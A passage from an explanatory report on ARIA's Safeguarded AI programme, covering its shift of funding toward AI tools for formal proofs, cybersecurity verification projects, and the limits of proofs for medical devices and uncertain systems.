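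ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research. ARIA (2025) said that November that it would probably have selected none of the applicants, because the programme's leaders now expected general AI progress to supply many of the capabilities they needed. According to Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), ARIA moved the £18 million for that phase into tools that AI agents can use to write and check formal models and proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

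The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces eight projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their targets include the code on millions of Android devices and the containment of AI agents. Ammann points to an earlier US defence programme in which verified components on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

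Medical experience suggests that software is a sensible place to start. A proof about software needs a description of the possible inputs and of what an attacker can do, which makes it more like a proof about a pump's buttons than one about a patient. Proofs that took less work would also have helped with some of the problems in earlier sections, such as the pacemaker firmware with too many states to check, but they would not have supplied the missing measurements of patients.

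Ammann acknowledges part of this difficulty. She writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. She also treats Dickson's question about matching a proof to a machine as an open problem.

She lists medical-device controllers among possible later applications. For physical systems in general, she describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller that engineers certify together, much like the Simplex architecture. For models of epidemics, ecosystems and economies, whose causes are less certain, she suggests verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Checking consistency could reveal contradictions between models, but not a false assumption they all share.
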